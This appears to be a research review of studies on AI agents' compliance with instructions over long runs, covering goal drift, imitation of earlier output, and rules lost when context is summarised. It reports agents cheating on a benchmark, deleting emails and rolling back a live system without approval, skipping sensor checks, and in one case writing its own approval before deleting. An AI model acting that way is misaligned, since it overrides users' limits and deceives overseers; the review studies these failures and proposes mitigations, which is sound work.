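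All three of these studies located where agents failed their tasks rather than where they broke rules. Barke and colleagues annotated 115 failed runs by hand and classed the critical failure as a failure to follow instructions or the plan in only 21. In one run they annotated, an AI shop assistant broke a rule at step 3 by answering a question about T-shirts without first verifying the customer's identity, then miscounted the T-shirts at step 7. They use the run to illustrate misread tool output, so a chart of critical failures could easily leave out the broken rule.

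### Which instructions fail from the start

In McMillan's experiment, which tested a simple formatting rule, Claude Code was most likely to add the required comment to the first functions it wrote. The agent reads and plans before it writes any code, so the first function is not its first step, but the result is still hard to reconcile with agents generally following instructions worst early in a run.

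The two findings are compatible if the kind of instruction matters more than its position. Adding a comment doesn't require an agent to give up its usual way of working, whereas patching before reproducing the bug does. In real projects, Voria and colleagues found a sharp split between instructions that agents followed consistently and those they essentially never followed. The results differed between agents and between types of instruction. They did not measure position. But an agent that never follows a rule will break it at the first opportunity and at every later one, so a reviewer who looks only at the opening could mistake a failure throughout the run for a problem with the opening.

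The evidence suggests that instructions that conflict with a trained habit can fail from the first steps, before the context has grown, but not that violations are more common at the start in general. The evidence that early steps have larger consequences is stronger, but it comes mainly from coding tasks of medium difficulty and concerns whether the agent finishes the task.

Whether an early violation does more harm than a late one depends on what it leads to. Deleting the only copy of a file is as bad at step 3 as at step 300. An opening plan that leaves out the need for approval before deleting files is worse than a single lapse, because the agent may delete files without asking every time it reaches that part of the plan. None of these studies tested how often agents write such plans. Liu and colleagues studied only plans that developers had written.

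Developers can find out which of their instructions conflict with an agent's habits by leaving the instructions out of a few runs, as Huang and colleagues did. If the agent consistently does something other than what they want, they should test whether the instruction changes that before relying on it. GPT-5 mini's response to reminders suggests that repeating the instruction may not be enough.

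## Long runs: how compliance changes as the context grows

An agent may follow an instruction for a while and then stop as its history grows. Several experiments have looked for this decline. Most measured whether the model broke its instructions rather than whether it failed at its task, but nearly all used toy rules, and many studied conversations in which the model only wrote replies.

### One formatting rule over thousands of functions

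McMillan tested how the layout of an instruction file affects compliance across 1,650 Claude Code sessions. Compliance did not detectably depend on the file's length, the position of the rule, the number of files or a contradictory instruction in a second file. It depended much more clearly on how many functions the agent had already written, which McMillan had not planned to test.

The sessions produced 16,050 functions. The agent never wrote the comment "// @tracked" in the 1,669 functions from sessions without the instruction. In most sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did one of five coding tasks on a small web project. Two of the tasks needed only one or two functions, so only the other three can show compliance changing during a run.

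On average, the odds of compliance fell by 5.6 per cent with each further function. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a compliance rate of 80 per cent means odds of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. With one more function, the odds would fall to 4 × 0.944 = 3.78, which is a compliance rate of 79 per cent. With ten more, the rate would be 69 per cent, and with twenty more, 56 per cent.

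McMillan's statistical model includes a separate baseline for each run, so the decline can't simply come from bad runs that happened to be long. But the size of the decline differed greatly between the three longer tasks. The last three columns of the table cover only components, the reusable parts of a web page.

| Task | Compliance, all functions | Change in odds per further function | Components, functions 1–3 | Components, functions 4–15 | Components, functions 16–23 |
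|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a login system | 73% | None detectable | 90% | 55% | 84% |
| Rework an existing sidebar | 45% | −4.5% | 66% | 35% | 24% |
| Build an analytics dashboard | 71% | −16.9% | 98% | 66% | 14% |

If compliance fell as it did in the dashboard task, an agent that starts at 80 per cent would be at 39 per cent ten functions later. In the login task, compliance dipped and then recovered, so there was no overall trend.

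Much of the decline came early. Of the 1,150 Sonnet sessions on the main project that had the instruction, 756 had at least one function without the comment. The two short tasks can account for only about 80 of these, so the agent must have broken the rule at least once in nearly every longer run. The median first omission was at the fourth function. First omissions tend to cluster near the start even when the risk is constant, but the figures for components show that compliance also fell early, dropping by more than 30 percentage points between the first three functions and the next twelve in all three tasks.

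After the agent first omitted the comment, it still wrote it in 55 per cent of later functions, so it had not abandoned the rule. McMillan suggests that the data may mix runs where the instruction never properly registered with runs where its influence weakened over time. The study can't separate the two.

McMillan traced the late recovery in the pooled figures to a growing share of page and layout files. In the sidebar and dashboard components, compliance kept falling. The mix of functions changed so much during the runs that it may also have contributed to the decline, and only an experiment that controls the order of the work could rule that out.

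McMillan noticed the pattern while looking at the results, so it needs independent replication. Chance is an unlikely explanation with this many functions, but a researcher who has already seen the data can choose among many ways to describe it. Smaller sets of sessions also showed a decline, of 6.6 per cent per function on a second codebase and 2.9 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6, though the Opus result was barely distinguishable from no decline.

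The runs were also short, with a median of 14 steps, so a nearly full context window probably wasn't why the agent left out the comment.

### Prohibitions and requirements

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports a steeper fall in compliance in a simulated debugging job run with 12 models. At the second turn (a turn is one message and the model's response), the agent reads a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three require it to begin every reply with "STATUS:", end it with "[AUDIT-OK]" and include an incident number. The other five forbid bullet points, headings, code blocks, the first person and the word "however". A script then asks a few specific questions and keeps telling the agent to continue. At some turn between 5 and 25, the script asks for a detailed incident report. The main results are based only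 on whether that report follows the rules.

In Gamage's headline result, compliance with prohibitions fell from 73 per cent at turn 5 to 33 per cent at turn 16, while compliance with requirements held at 100 per cent. The fall comes from one prohibition in one model, Mistral Large 3, which avoided bullet points in 22 of 30 reports at turn 5 and 10 of 30 at turn 16. The model also used more code blocks as the conversation went on, but it followed each of the other three prohibitions in at least 87 per cent of reports at every turn measured.

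Gamage has results for individual rules from only three other models, and they differ. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 60 per cent at turn 5 to 10 per cent at turn 25, but it also left out the required "[AUDIT-OK]" in more than half of its reports at every depth. Nemotron 120B showed no steady decline. Gemma 4 31B broke none of the rules.

A preregistered replication on DeepSeek V4 Pro found the reverse. At ten turns, the model never met the requirement but followed prohibitions 39 per cent of the time. The replication covered 1,800 sessions and was part of a larger study of rules written with bracketed words in capitals, such as RESOLVE, AWAIT and FATAL.

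The DeepSeek result is hard to interpret as a decline, because a model that ignores a requirement from the start would also score zero at turn 10. The filler conversation also happened to repeat words from the rules, so longer conversations contained more accidental reminders. When the researchers switched to neutral filler in 200 further sessions, most of the ambiguous replies disappeared.

It therefore seems unsafe to assume that models keep following requirements but gradually stop following prohibitions. McMillan's rule was a requirement, and compliance with it fell. How much a rule conflicts with the model's habits may matter more. A model that tends to put bullet points in long reports has to depart from that habit in every section, whereas it can easily avoid the word "however". Gamage did not run the models without the rules, so this is a guess.

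### Pressure from the conversation

Gamage's script mostly told the agent to carry on. Real users also ask for changes, some of which make the original rules harder to follow. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, tested this with 38 research briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints, such as limits on resources, and a few forbidden moves. Seven models wrote research proposals over six turns. In one version the user said only "Continue.", while in another the user pressed for improvements with requests such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component". The models had no tools, so the study tested whether they followed instructions in conversation rather than in an agent's run.

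Both versions had the same number of turns, but the models kept to the constraints less well under pressure, by an average of about a third of a point on a four-point scale. Human raters found an outright violation in 7.7 per cent of the proposals models wrote in a single reply and in 36.6 per cent of those they wrote under pressure.

The models varied widely around these averages. Claude Opus 4.6 judged that GPT-5.4 had stretched or broken at least one constraint in 7.9 per cent of its runs under pressure, and that Llama 3.3 70B had done so in 93.4 per cent. When GPT-5.4 was the judge, the figures were 42.1 and 96.1 per cent, so the absolute levels depend heavily on the judge. Most of the lapses Opus found were stretched constraints rather than plain violations.

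The budget limit still applied when the user asked for another component. Nobody had lifted it, and GPT-5.4 usually managed to improve the proposal within it, though the request could arguably be read as a newer instruction that accepted a more expensive study. Agents often face similar requests, for example when a user who has asked for approval before deletions later says to get the job finished.

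The models violated only 2.5 per cent of prohibitions here, compared with 19.8 per cent of limits on resources. But a language model sorted the constraints into these types, and no person checked its sorting.

In conversations with less pressure, length alone seems to have little effect on compliance. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven models one lasting rule each, such as a fixed format or a numerical limit, and then asked related questions that did not mention it. A reply succeeded only if it followed the rule and also answered the question, so the failures include both broken rules and unanswered questions. The average success rate was 90.9 per cent at turn 3 and 90.0 per cent at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 64 to 54 per cent, but with about 25 replies at each depth, two or three more failures would be enough to produce that drop.

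Zhu and Yuan also ran the other six models for 50 turns, using only rules about numbers, format and logic. The models complied in 94.4 per cent of tests at turn 12, 95.8 per cent at turn 30 and 90.3 per cent at turn 50. Compliance at turn 50 was lowest for numerical rules, at 79.2 per cent, and all five failures on these rules involved counting something within the reply. The models could still state each of those rules correctly, so they may have miscounted rather than disregarded the rule.

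### Imitation of earlier output

Language models tend to continue patterns in their context. If an agent has already broken a rule five times, its context contains five recent violations, while the rule itself may appear only once, much earlier. For the same reason, past compliance should make later compliance more likely.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, looked for this effect in simulated stock trading. The agent's main goal was to minimise the emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Its system prompt told it to pursue profit until it met a set target, then return to the main goal and sell its high-emission shares. The researchers varied how long the profit phase lasted and measured what the agent did afterwards.

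The study used two scores to measure departures from an instruction, not poor trading. It compared each agent with a baseline agent that had pursued low emissions from the start. If the baseline agent put 80 per cent of its available money into low-emission shares and the tested agent only 60 per cent, the tested agent's drift score was 0.2. A separate score covered high-emission shares that the tested agent should have sold but kept.

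Three of the four models drifted substantially, and all four drifted more after a longer profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always invested new money correctly, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. It only occasionally failed to sell old shares. All four models date from 2024.

To test whether distance from the instruction caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance alone was not enough to cause it. They then restored the users' messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool calls with random strings. The agent drifted more as the number of these strings increased.

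This is weak evidence for imitation. An agent that copies its own gibberish can't trade, and the score counts that as maximum drift, even though copying gibberish is different from continuing to pursue the wrong goal. Most correlations between this test and the original drift were also not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *Inherited Goal Drift*, using the same trading simulation with newer models. The agents' main goal was profit, but emails and news reports urged them to care about emissions instead. These models kept to the goal almost perfectly for 30 steps. The researchers then had them take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned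 to the goal.

The same models had resisted the same pressure for just as long in their own runs, so the difference comes from the earlier agent's behaviour rather than from length or pressure. The new agent imitated that behaviour, but it also inherited a portfolio full of the wrong shares. In a related experiment, many models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the old shares. GPT-5 mini followed the goal consistently once the prompt made clear that its budget included the shares it already held. When Menon and colleagues repeated the takeover in a simulated emergency department, where the agent had to put a queue of patients in order, only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably.

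Menon and colleagues also tested how an agent's own past actions affect whether it follows a new goal. They had an agent pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its system prompt to make low emissions the goal, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that could reason before acting usually switched. In some models, 15 steps of past behaviour can therefore outweigh a plain instruction at the top of the prompt.

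### A robot that skips its checks

If imitation matters, shortening the history should remove good examples as well as bad ones. In a relevant experiment, reported in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) had four models control a humanoid robot, mostly in a text simulation, over 40 sessions of 100 turns. The system prompt contained five safety rules, such as moving at no more than 30 per cent speed when a person is within a metre, and also told the model to check the relevant sensors before every movement.

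Late in the sessions, when the battery had fallen below 15 per cent, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash began to check only the battery. Claude skipped the camera and distance checks for up to 15 turns in a row. This broke the instruction to check, but it caused no unsafe movement, because the robot already had to refuse to move when the battery was low. The length of the session may have had little to do with the skipped checks, since the low battery gave the models a reason to think the other checks were pointless.

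In half of the sessions, the program kept only the latest 20 messages word for word, condensed everything older into a summary and pointed out changes in the sensor readings. The safety rules stayed in the system prompt, so summarising the history could not remove them. With the shorter history, the number of turns in which Claude skipped checks fell from nine per session to almost none. Procedural lapses of all kinds, including needless refusals, fell by 42 to 57 per cent in the three commercial models.

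With the shorter history, GPT-4o mini instead skipped checks more often, and its safety violations rose from 3.8 to 7.2 per session. Bajrami and colleagues suggest that shortening the history removed the early turns in which the model had established its routine of checking every sensor, which fits the imitation account well. However, the rise in violations is based on five sessions of each kind, and the counts in the five with full history varied widely (0, 6, 0, 13 and 0). The rise also did not recur when the researchers repeated the test in a physics simulation, where GPT-4o mini committed 34 violations with the full history and 29 with the shorter one.

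### Attention to distant text

A more direct explanation is that the rule carries less weight as other text accumulates. A language model processes each new token by combining information from earlier ones, giving each a share of its attention, and the shares add up to one. If the model spread its attention evenly, a prompt of P tokens followed by t more would receive a share of P / (P + t). A 100-token prompt would receive 10 per cent of the attention after 900 more tokens and 1 per cent after 9,900.

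Real models don't spread their attention evenly, so Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how long a prompt's trace lasts inside the model. Xiang added the same text after two different prompts and compared the model's internal states at each point in that text. Any difference had to come from the prompts. In trained models, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−α), where t is the distance into the added text and α is between about 0.55 and 0.7. At that rate, the difference ten times further into the text is between 20 and 28 per cent as large.

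Xiang also proves that, under certain conditions, the trace must eventually shrink almost as fast as 1/t. For trained models, this result applies only at lengths far beyond those in the experiments, so the measured rates are more useful. Those rates were measured on small models, with at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and on texts of about 2,000 tokens or less. A fainter internal trace also doesn't necessarily mean that a model breaks more rules.

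Xiang's experiment deliberately excludes the effect of an agent's own earlier actions, which can help an instruction last. People wrote the added text without seeing the prompts, whereas an agent's history includes actions that the instruction has already shaped. If the agent pays less attention to the rule as the run goes on, it may imitate its earlier actions more. Its history would then support the rule if it had complied from the start, but undermine the rule if it had broken it early.

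McMillan's results fit this only partly. Compliance fell even though every function with the comment gave the model an example to copy. Gamage prefers the attention explanation for the rise in bullet points, but by turn 16 a model may have used bullet points in many of its own replies, and the experiment can't separate the effect of attention from the effect of copying those replies. Gamage proposes separating them by testing the model at a late turn with a history edited to be perfectly compliant.

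Kruthof found, as did Zhu and Yuan, that models could usually restate a rule they were breaking. In Kruthof's study, the model could do so in every pressured run, after a correction for answers cut short by a length limit. In Zhu and Yuan's study, it could do so in 70 of 79 failures. These results rule out forgetting, in the sense of the rule becoming unavailable, but not weaker attention, because a direct question about the rules draws the model's attention back to them in a way that an ordinary step doesn't.

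The best evidence for attention as a cause comes from Xiang, who artificially increased a model's attention to its instruction. The model then followed the instruction better, though it also began to echo the instruction's wording. In longer conversations, a boost that grew with the length of the text did no better than a constant boost of the same average size. So more attention to instructions seems to help, but there is no sign yet that compensating for distance adds any further benefit.

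### Turns or tokens

Gamage tested whether compliance declines with the number of turns or the number of tokens by adding descriptions of 20 irrelevant cloud-computing tools to the prompt, which increased the average context at turn 5 from about 2,600 to 12,600 tokens. With the longer prompt, compliance with the ban on bullet points at that turn was 50 per cent instead of 73 for Mistral Large 3, and 10 per cent instead of 60 for Qwen 3.5. Across all the trials, the number of tokens predicted failures, and the number of turns did not improve the prediction.

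The kind of text mattered too. Gamage also tested two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, with descriptions of simple monitoring tools that were at least as long as the cloud-computing descriptions. Gamage estimated that added length accounted for 38 per cent of the effect in Gemini and none of it in Llama, and that the rest came from the subject matter of the cloud-computing descriptions. Together with the repeated-token test by Arike and colleagues, this suggests that length alone does much less harm than text that is relevant to the task or gives the model something to imitate.

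This makes any fixed limit on turns unreliable. Gamage proposes a "Safe Turn Depth", the turn at which compliance with a rule falls to 50 per cent, though an agent that breaks a rule half the time is not safe in any ordinary sense. Gamage puts this depth at 10.6 turns for Mistral (uncertainty interval 5.0 to 16.7) and 7.1 for Qwen. Both estimates match the trials without the extra tool descriptions. With the descriptions added, Mistral's compliance was already down to 50 per cent at turn 5, and Qwen's was far lower.

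In McMillan's data, the number of functions written predicted compliance better than the number of steps or the time elapsed. That may be specific to a rule about functions. Still, a developer who wants to know when an instruction starts to fail would benefit from counting how often the agent has had to apply it, as well as tracking how long the agent has been running.

### Gradual or sudden decline

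Compliance averaged over many runs can decline gradually even if each run breaks a rule abruptly but at a different point. Gamage's curve for Mistral can't show whether compliance within a run falls gradually or abruptly, because each trial contributes only one report at one depth.

Kruthof followed two models turn by turn and found a sudden change in one of them. Under pressure, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stretched or broke a constraint in 42 per cent of its proposals at turn 1, 79 per cent at turn 2 and 87 per cent at turn 5. Most of the increase came right after the user's first request for an improvement. GPT-5.4 never went above 21 per cent under the same requests. Neither model showed such a jump when the user said only "Continue."

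The coding agent in McMillan's study usually missed a required comment early on, then went back and forth between following the rule and breaking it. In the trading runs where Menon and colleagues changed the system prompt, models almost always followed one goal or the other completely. A choice between two opposing goals may leave less room for partial compliance than a small formatting rule that applies to each new function.

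These experiments therefore don't support a single curve for how compliance declines as the context grows. A late failure can also easily be mistaken for a decline. When Kruthof gave Flash-Lite coding briefs instead of research briefs, it stretched or broke a constraint in 16 of 20 runs under pressure. This resembled its behaviour on the research briefs, but the model had also stretched or broken a constraint in 19 of 20 single-reply runs on the coding briefs.

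## When the context is summarised and rules are lost

In most of the long runs described so far, the rule was still in the prompt when the agent broke it. Compaction can remove the rule from the prompt altogether, even if the context is summarised only once.

### How compaction works

Most agent programs start compaction when the context window is 90 to 95 per cent full, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). Developers who use Anthropic's interface can set their own threshold. They can also request a summary whenever they want one, as Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains.

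The program prompts a model, usually the one doing the task, to summarise the history so far. The wording of this prompt varies, and *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two examples. Anthropic's prompt covers anything that would help the model continue, including "the state, next steps, learnings etc.", but does not mention rules. The prompt in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, requires fixed headings, including one for constraints and preferences.

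The program then starts a fresh context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. Some programs also keep the last few messages word for word, but everything else is gone. The summaries in Wang and colleagues' tests were on average 182 times shorter than the 100,000-token histories they replaced.

A rule in the system prompt survives summarisation because the program sends the system prompt again in full. Claude Code also reloads the CLAUDE.md file in the project's main folder. But it loads some rules only when it opens a file they apply to. These rules become part of the conversation, so the summary replaces them. Anthropic advises developers to move any rule that must persist into the main CLAUDE.md file.

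A rule the user typed at the start of the conversation survives only if the summary repeats it. The model that writes the next summary receives the previous summary and the work done since, but not the user's original message. Once a rule is missing from one summary, later summaries will normally lack it too, unless somebody states it again. If each summary had a 90 per cent chance of keeping a rule, the rule would have about a 35 per cent chance (0.9^10) of surviving ten summaries.

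### How many rules the summaries lose

Salle and colleagues counted the lost rules in runs on ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The user's first message contains three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet and must write an original implementation. The summariser was explicitly asked to include constraints that should persist.

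Even so, the first summary lacked 0.92 of the three rules on average, the tenth lacked 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. These figures come from a judge model. A person labelled 110 of the summaries without seeing the judge's verdicts and mostly agreed with them. Where the two differed, the judge had usually been too lenient. The results varied widely between models.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
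|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of rules missing per summary, of three | 0.51 | 1.76 | 2.73 |
| Summaries missing at least one rule | 43% | 90% | 99% |
| Summaries missing all three rules | 0% | 25% | 80% |

On average, the first summary kept 69 per cent of the rules. After ten summaries 36 per cent survived, compared with only about 3 per cent if each summary had kept 69 per cent of the rules remaining. Differences between models probably explain much of this, since GPT-5.3-Codex usually lost all three rules at once and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. When compaction started at 160,000 tokens, the lowest threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex also averaged about 28 summaries per run across the study's benchmarks, against 15 for GPT-5.4 and 5 for Claude Opus 4.6. It may therefore account for a large share of the latest summaries and make the average loss look steeper than it is for any one model.

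Ordinary runs of these models would include fewer summaries. The researchers triggered compaction at 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, although two of the three models have context windows of about 1 million tokens.

A developer who tracks only task scores could easily miss the loss of rules, because for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, neither early nor frequent compaction measurably affected how well the agent did the task. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent can reread its own files to find out what it has built, whereas the rules exist only in the conversation.

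The same study examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 constraints before a compaction. The summaries omitted 6.2 per cent of feature requirements, which describe what to build. They omitted 35.9 per cent of instructions about how to work and 36.8 per cent of limits on scope, such as leaving a certain file alone. "Ask before deleting files" would be an instruction about how to work. With a second judge model, the overall loss rate was 24.5 per cent instead of 19, but feature requirements were still omitted least often.

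Whether a rule survives also depends on when the user states it. Wang and colleagues inserted rules into 100,000-token records of agents using tools. Their best open-weight summariser kept 36 per cent of the rules from the start of the record, 57 per cent from the middle and 80 per cent from the end. Rules in the opening message, where people tend to put them, are therefore the least likely to survive compaction.

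Summaries of shorter histories kept more of the opening rules, about 90 per cent at 10,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues did not track rules through repeated summaries, but if each summary kept 90 per cent, ten would leave about 35 per cent, roughly the same as one summary of 100,000 tokens. Summarising earlier may therefore preserve no more rules in a long run.

These histories were somewhat artificial, because the researchers had joined several shorter ones. But the problem also appeared in unaltered runs of coding agents, where no summariser kept more than 28.6 per cent of 126 constraints from real GitHub issues.

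### What agents do once the rule is missing

Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment based on Yue's email case to measure broken instructions. They gave an agent running gpt-oss-120b a working delete tool and told it to go through an inbox of 460 emails and suggest deletions, but "don't act until I tell you to". The program compacted the history at 100,000 tokens and then sent messages such as "Keep going.", none of which approved a deletion.

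No agent deleted an email before the compaction. Afterwards, 30 of 100 sessions contained at least one unauthorised deletion. The summary omitted the rule in 75 sessions, and 28 of those (37 per cent) contained a deletion, compared with 2 of the 25 sessions (8 per cent) where the summary kept the rule.

The clean record before compaction is only limited evidence that compaction caused the deletions. The researchers ran just 20 first halves and continued each one five times. They also had no comparison group that kept its full history for the rest of the inbox, so some of the deletions might have happened without compaction once the agent had a list of emails to delete.

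A better comparison is with sessions that continued from the same summaries and inbox state, but with the rule restated in the first message after compaction. The agent deleted emails in 13 of these 100 sessions, so restating the rule prevented more than half of the violations.

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) controlled what the summary contained. In one simulated task, the user asks for a plan to restore the previous version of some software after a failed update. The agent must not carry out the plan itself, and if a trial run fails, it must wait for the person in charge of the release. The trial run fails, and a tool for restoring the old version then becomes available.

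When the summary included the restrictions, one model reported the failure and asked for approval. When the summary gave only the goal, the failed trial and the fact that a direct rollback was possible, the same model changed the live system. Across four such tasks and five models, agents took the forbidden action in 87 of 100 runs when the summary omitted the restrictions, but in none of the 100 runs with the full history and none of the 100 with a summary that kept the restrictions.

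The rule clearly restrained the agents in these tasks, since they usually did the forbidden thing without it. But the researchers left the restrictions out on purpose and chose four tasks that had already produced many violations, so the 87 per cent figure doesn't estimate how often compaction causes trouble. Over a wider set of ten, the rate was 62 per cent, ranging from 30 per cent for one model to 92 per cent for another. Some agents asked for permission even without being told to.

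In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) let models write the summaries themselves. Each of the nine tasks has a rule, followed by unrelated work and then a request that would break the rule. For example, the agent must never email anyone outside the company, and the user later asks it to email an external lawyer. Seven models never broke the rules with the full history, but broke them in 30 per cent of trials after one compaction. When no rule was given, they did what it would have forbidden in 47 per cent of trials.

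These violations depended on whether the summary included the rule. When three judge models examined 81 of the compacted trials, they found no violations in the 18 where the summary kept the rule and violations in 40 per cent of the other 63. The model that wrote the summary seemed to matter more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7 per cent of trials with its own summaries and in 53 per cent with summaries by DeepSeek, though each figure comes from only 15 trials.

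Chen's summaries were deliberately short, which made losses more likely. When the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88 to 23 per cent, and violations rose from 7 to 28 per cent. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which reached 78 per cent after four rounds.

Violations of rules specific to an organisation, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write only in English, rose by 50 percentage points after compaction. Violations of rules such as not disclosing someone's social security number rose by 6 points. The models tend to refuse requests to break rules like this anyway, so they need the written rule less.

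### When the cheating began

Salle and colleagues write that agents in their ProgramBench runs began cheating before the first compaction, and that lost rules therefore can't explain why they started. Their detailed figures support this for only one of the three models.

In 10 of the 12 runs where Claude Opus 4.6 cheated, it first did so before any compaction, typically within about the first 30 of roughly 1,400 steps. Compaction can't have caused the cheating in those 10 runs, because the agent still had the user's original message. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent that is already cheating may be less likely to include the rule in its summary.

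By contrast, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex cheated in 21 runs between them, and the cheating began before the first compaction in only one of those runs. In 15, the first violation came after a summary that had left out the rule being broken. But these models' summaries left out most of the rules most of the time, so most violations would have followed such a summary even if the omission had no effect.

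To test whether agents break rules more often when a summary omits them, the researchers took runs with no cheating before the first compaction and checked each rule after each summary. Agents broke 0.6 per cent of the missing rules and 0.3 per cent of the retained ones before the next summary. There were only 26 violations, all of the ban on using the internet, so the difference could easily be chance. In the real coding sessions, agents broke 29 per cent of the missing constraints that came up again and 19 per cent of the retained ones, a difference that could also be chance.

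The ProgramBench rates are much lower than those of Ying and colleagues or Chen, probably because agents in those two studies had a useful but forbidden action available soon after the summary. A ProgramBench agent can go from one summary to the next without a particular reason to use the internet. Consistent with this, Ying and colleagues found no violations when they removed the restrictions from the summary but did not give the agent the forbidden tool.

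### Absent rules and ignored rules

An agent can break a rule because the rule is no longer in its context, or despite the rule still being there. Restoring the text can fix only the first kind of failure.

The 13 inbox sessions with deletions after the reminder belong to the second kind, because the rule was in the newest message when the agent resumed work. In one, the agent wrote its own statement that seemed to grant approval and deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails.

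Wang and colleagues did not test why the reminder failed. The agent still had much of the inbox to process after the reminder, so the rule may have lost influence as the context grew again. The summary may also have undermined the rule. In one session the researchers describe, the summary changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam. A reminder added after a summary like that contradicts it but leaves the error in the context.

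Agents in the same studies also ignored rules they still had, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in its early cheating. In the six tasks that Ying and colleagues studied first, agents with all the restrictions in view took an available forbidden action in 9.3 per cent of runs. In the real coding sessions, agents broke 4 of the 38 instructions about method or scope that survived the summary and came up again.

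The table gives the share of sessions or trials with a violation in the three experiments that restored or kept the rule.

| Experiment | Full history | Summary, no rule added | Summary, rule kept or restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, inbox | 0% | 30% | 13% |
| Ying and colleagues, four tasks | 0% | 87% (rule removed on purpose) | 0% |
| Chen, nine tasks | 0% | 30% | 0% |

The two zeros in the last column come from much shorter tests than the inbox case. Chen's trials end with a single action, and in the rollback example the forbidden tool appears within three steps. These results are good evidence that an agent follows a restored rule at the next opportunity, but they provide little evidence about whether it still follows the rule after handling another hundred emails.

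Anyone investigating a violation can usually tell the two failures apart by searching for the rule in the latest summary and everything after it. If the rule isn't there, the remedy is to make sure it survives compaction. If it is there, better summaries won't help, and the rule may need a hard check.

### Keeping the rule in the context

Telling the summariser to preserve the user's rules saved many more of them in one test, but most were still lost. Wang and colleagues added such an instruction to Anthropic's request and tried it on long chats. The share of rules that survived rose from 1.3 to 24.8 per cent with one model and from 3.3 to 37.6 per cent with another.

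It works better for the program to store the rules separately, put them back into the context word for word after every compaction and check that they are still there, a method Chen calls constraint pinning. The pinned text took up about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in all seven models. Pinning still worked when Chen pinned the relevant rule among 15 others. It also didn't make agents too cautious. They completed 99 per cent of permitted actions with the rule pinned, compared with 90 per cent when it was only in the full history.

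Putting the rule in the system prompt worked equally well in Chen's tests, though this depends on the program preserving the system prompt. It is the simplest solution for rules the developer knows in advance, but it can't cover a rule a user adds halfway through a run.

For those, Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any lasting instruction to a separate list, which the program then appended to the summary. The list captured 90 to 95 per cent of the rules, depending on the type of session. The researchers tested compliance mainly with two-answer questions in which one answer followed the rule. Models picked that answer about 54 per cent of the time with the summary alone, little better than guessing, and at least 93 per cent of the time with the list added.

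They also tested six of the rules in a version where the model could use tools freely. The model complied in 32 per cent of the scorable cases with the summary alone and in 99.7 per cent when the rule itself followed the summary. With the full history, where the rule was 100,000 tokens back, it complied in 73 per cent. So a model can follow a rule more reliably when it comes right after a summary than when it is at the top of a long history, at least for the next action.

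The list was least reliable for rules about what the agent may do, such as not sending emails on the user's behalf. It missed about 12 per cent of these, compared with 3 per cent of preferences such as using metric units. A program that relies on automatic extraction could therefore show users the list and let them correct it before the first compaction.

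## After an error or a blocked action

Unlike compaction, which can remove a rule from the agent's context, an obstacle leaves the rule in place but makes following it more disruptive. In the coding run described earlier, asking before a deletion is a small interruption while the work is going well, but it halts the whole job once the lock file blocks the database.

### Mistakes, tool failures and restrictions

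Some problems are much more likely than others to lead an agent to break its instructions. An agent can usually undo its own mistake, such as an edit to the wrong file, and carry on without being tempted to break a rule. Most tool failures are similar. If a server doesn't respond, the agent can try again or use another tool. The lock file is an exception because the easiest way past it is forbidden.

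Only a restriction puts a rule directly between the agent and its goal. The program may deny a command, a website may require payment, or a person may refuse permission. The agent can then accept the restriction, perhaps leaving the task unfinished, or get around it and finish. A hard check creates such a restriction every time it stops an action.

Tool failures and restrictions also appear in the log as they happen, so a program can respond immediately, but an agent's own mistake may produce no error message. Watching the agent more closely after an error is therefore practical for timeouts and denied commands, but not necessarily for mistakes.

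Unfortunately, the best data are about mistakes, where instructions are least at stake. The evidence on restrictions consists largely of individual cases.

### What happens after a first mistake

For TRAVERSE, Rahman and colleagues analysed 2,518 agent runs: 1,851 on tasks in a terminal (which they call computer use), 565 on real software problems, and 102 on biological data analysis. The software and computer-use runs averaged about 30 steps and came from models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, which are well behind today's best. The study measured task errors, not broken instructions.

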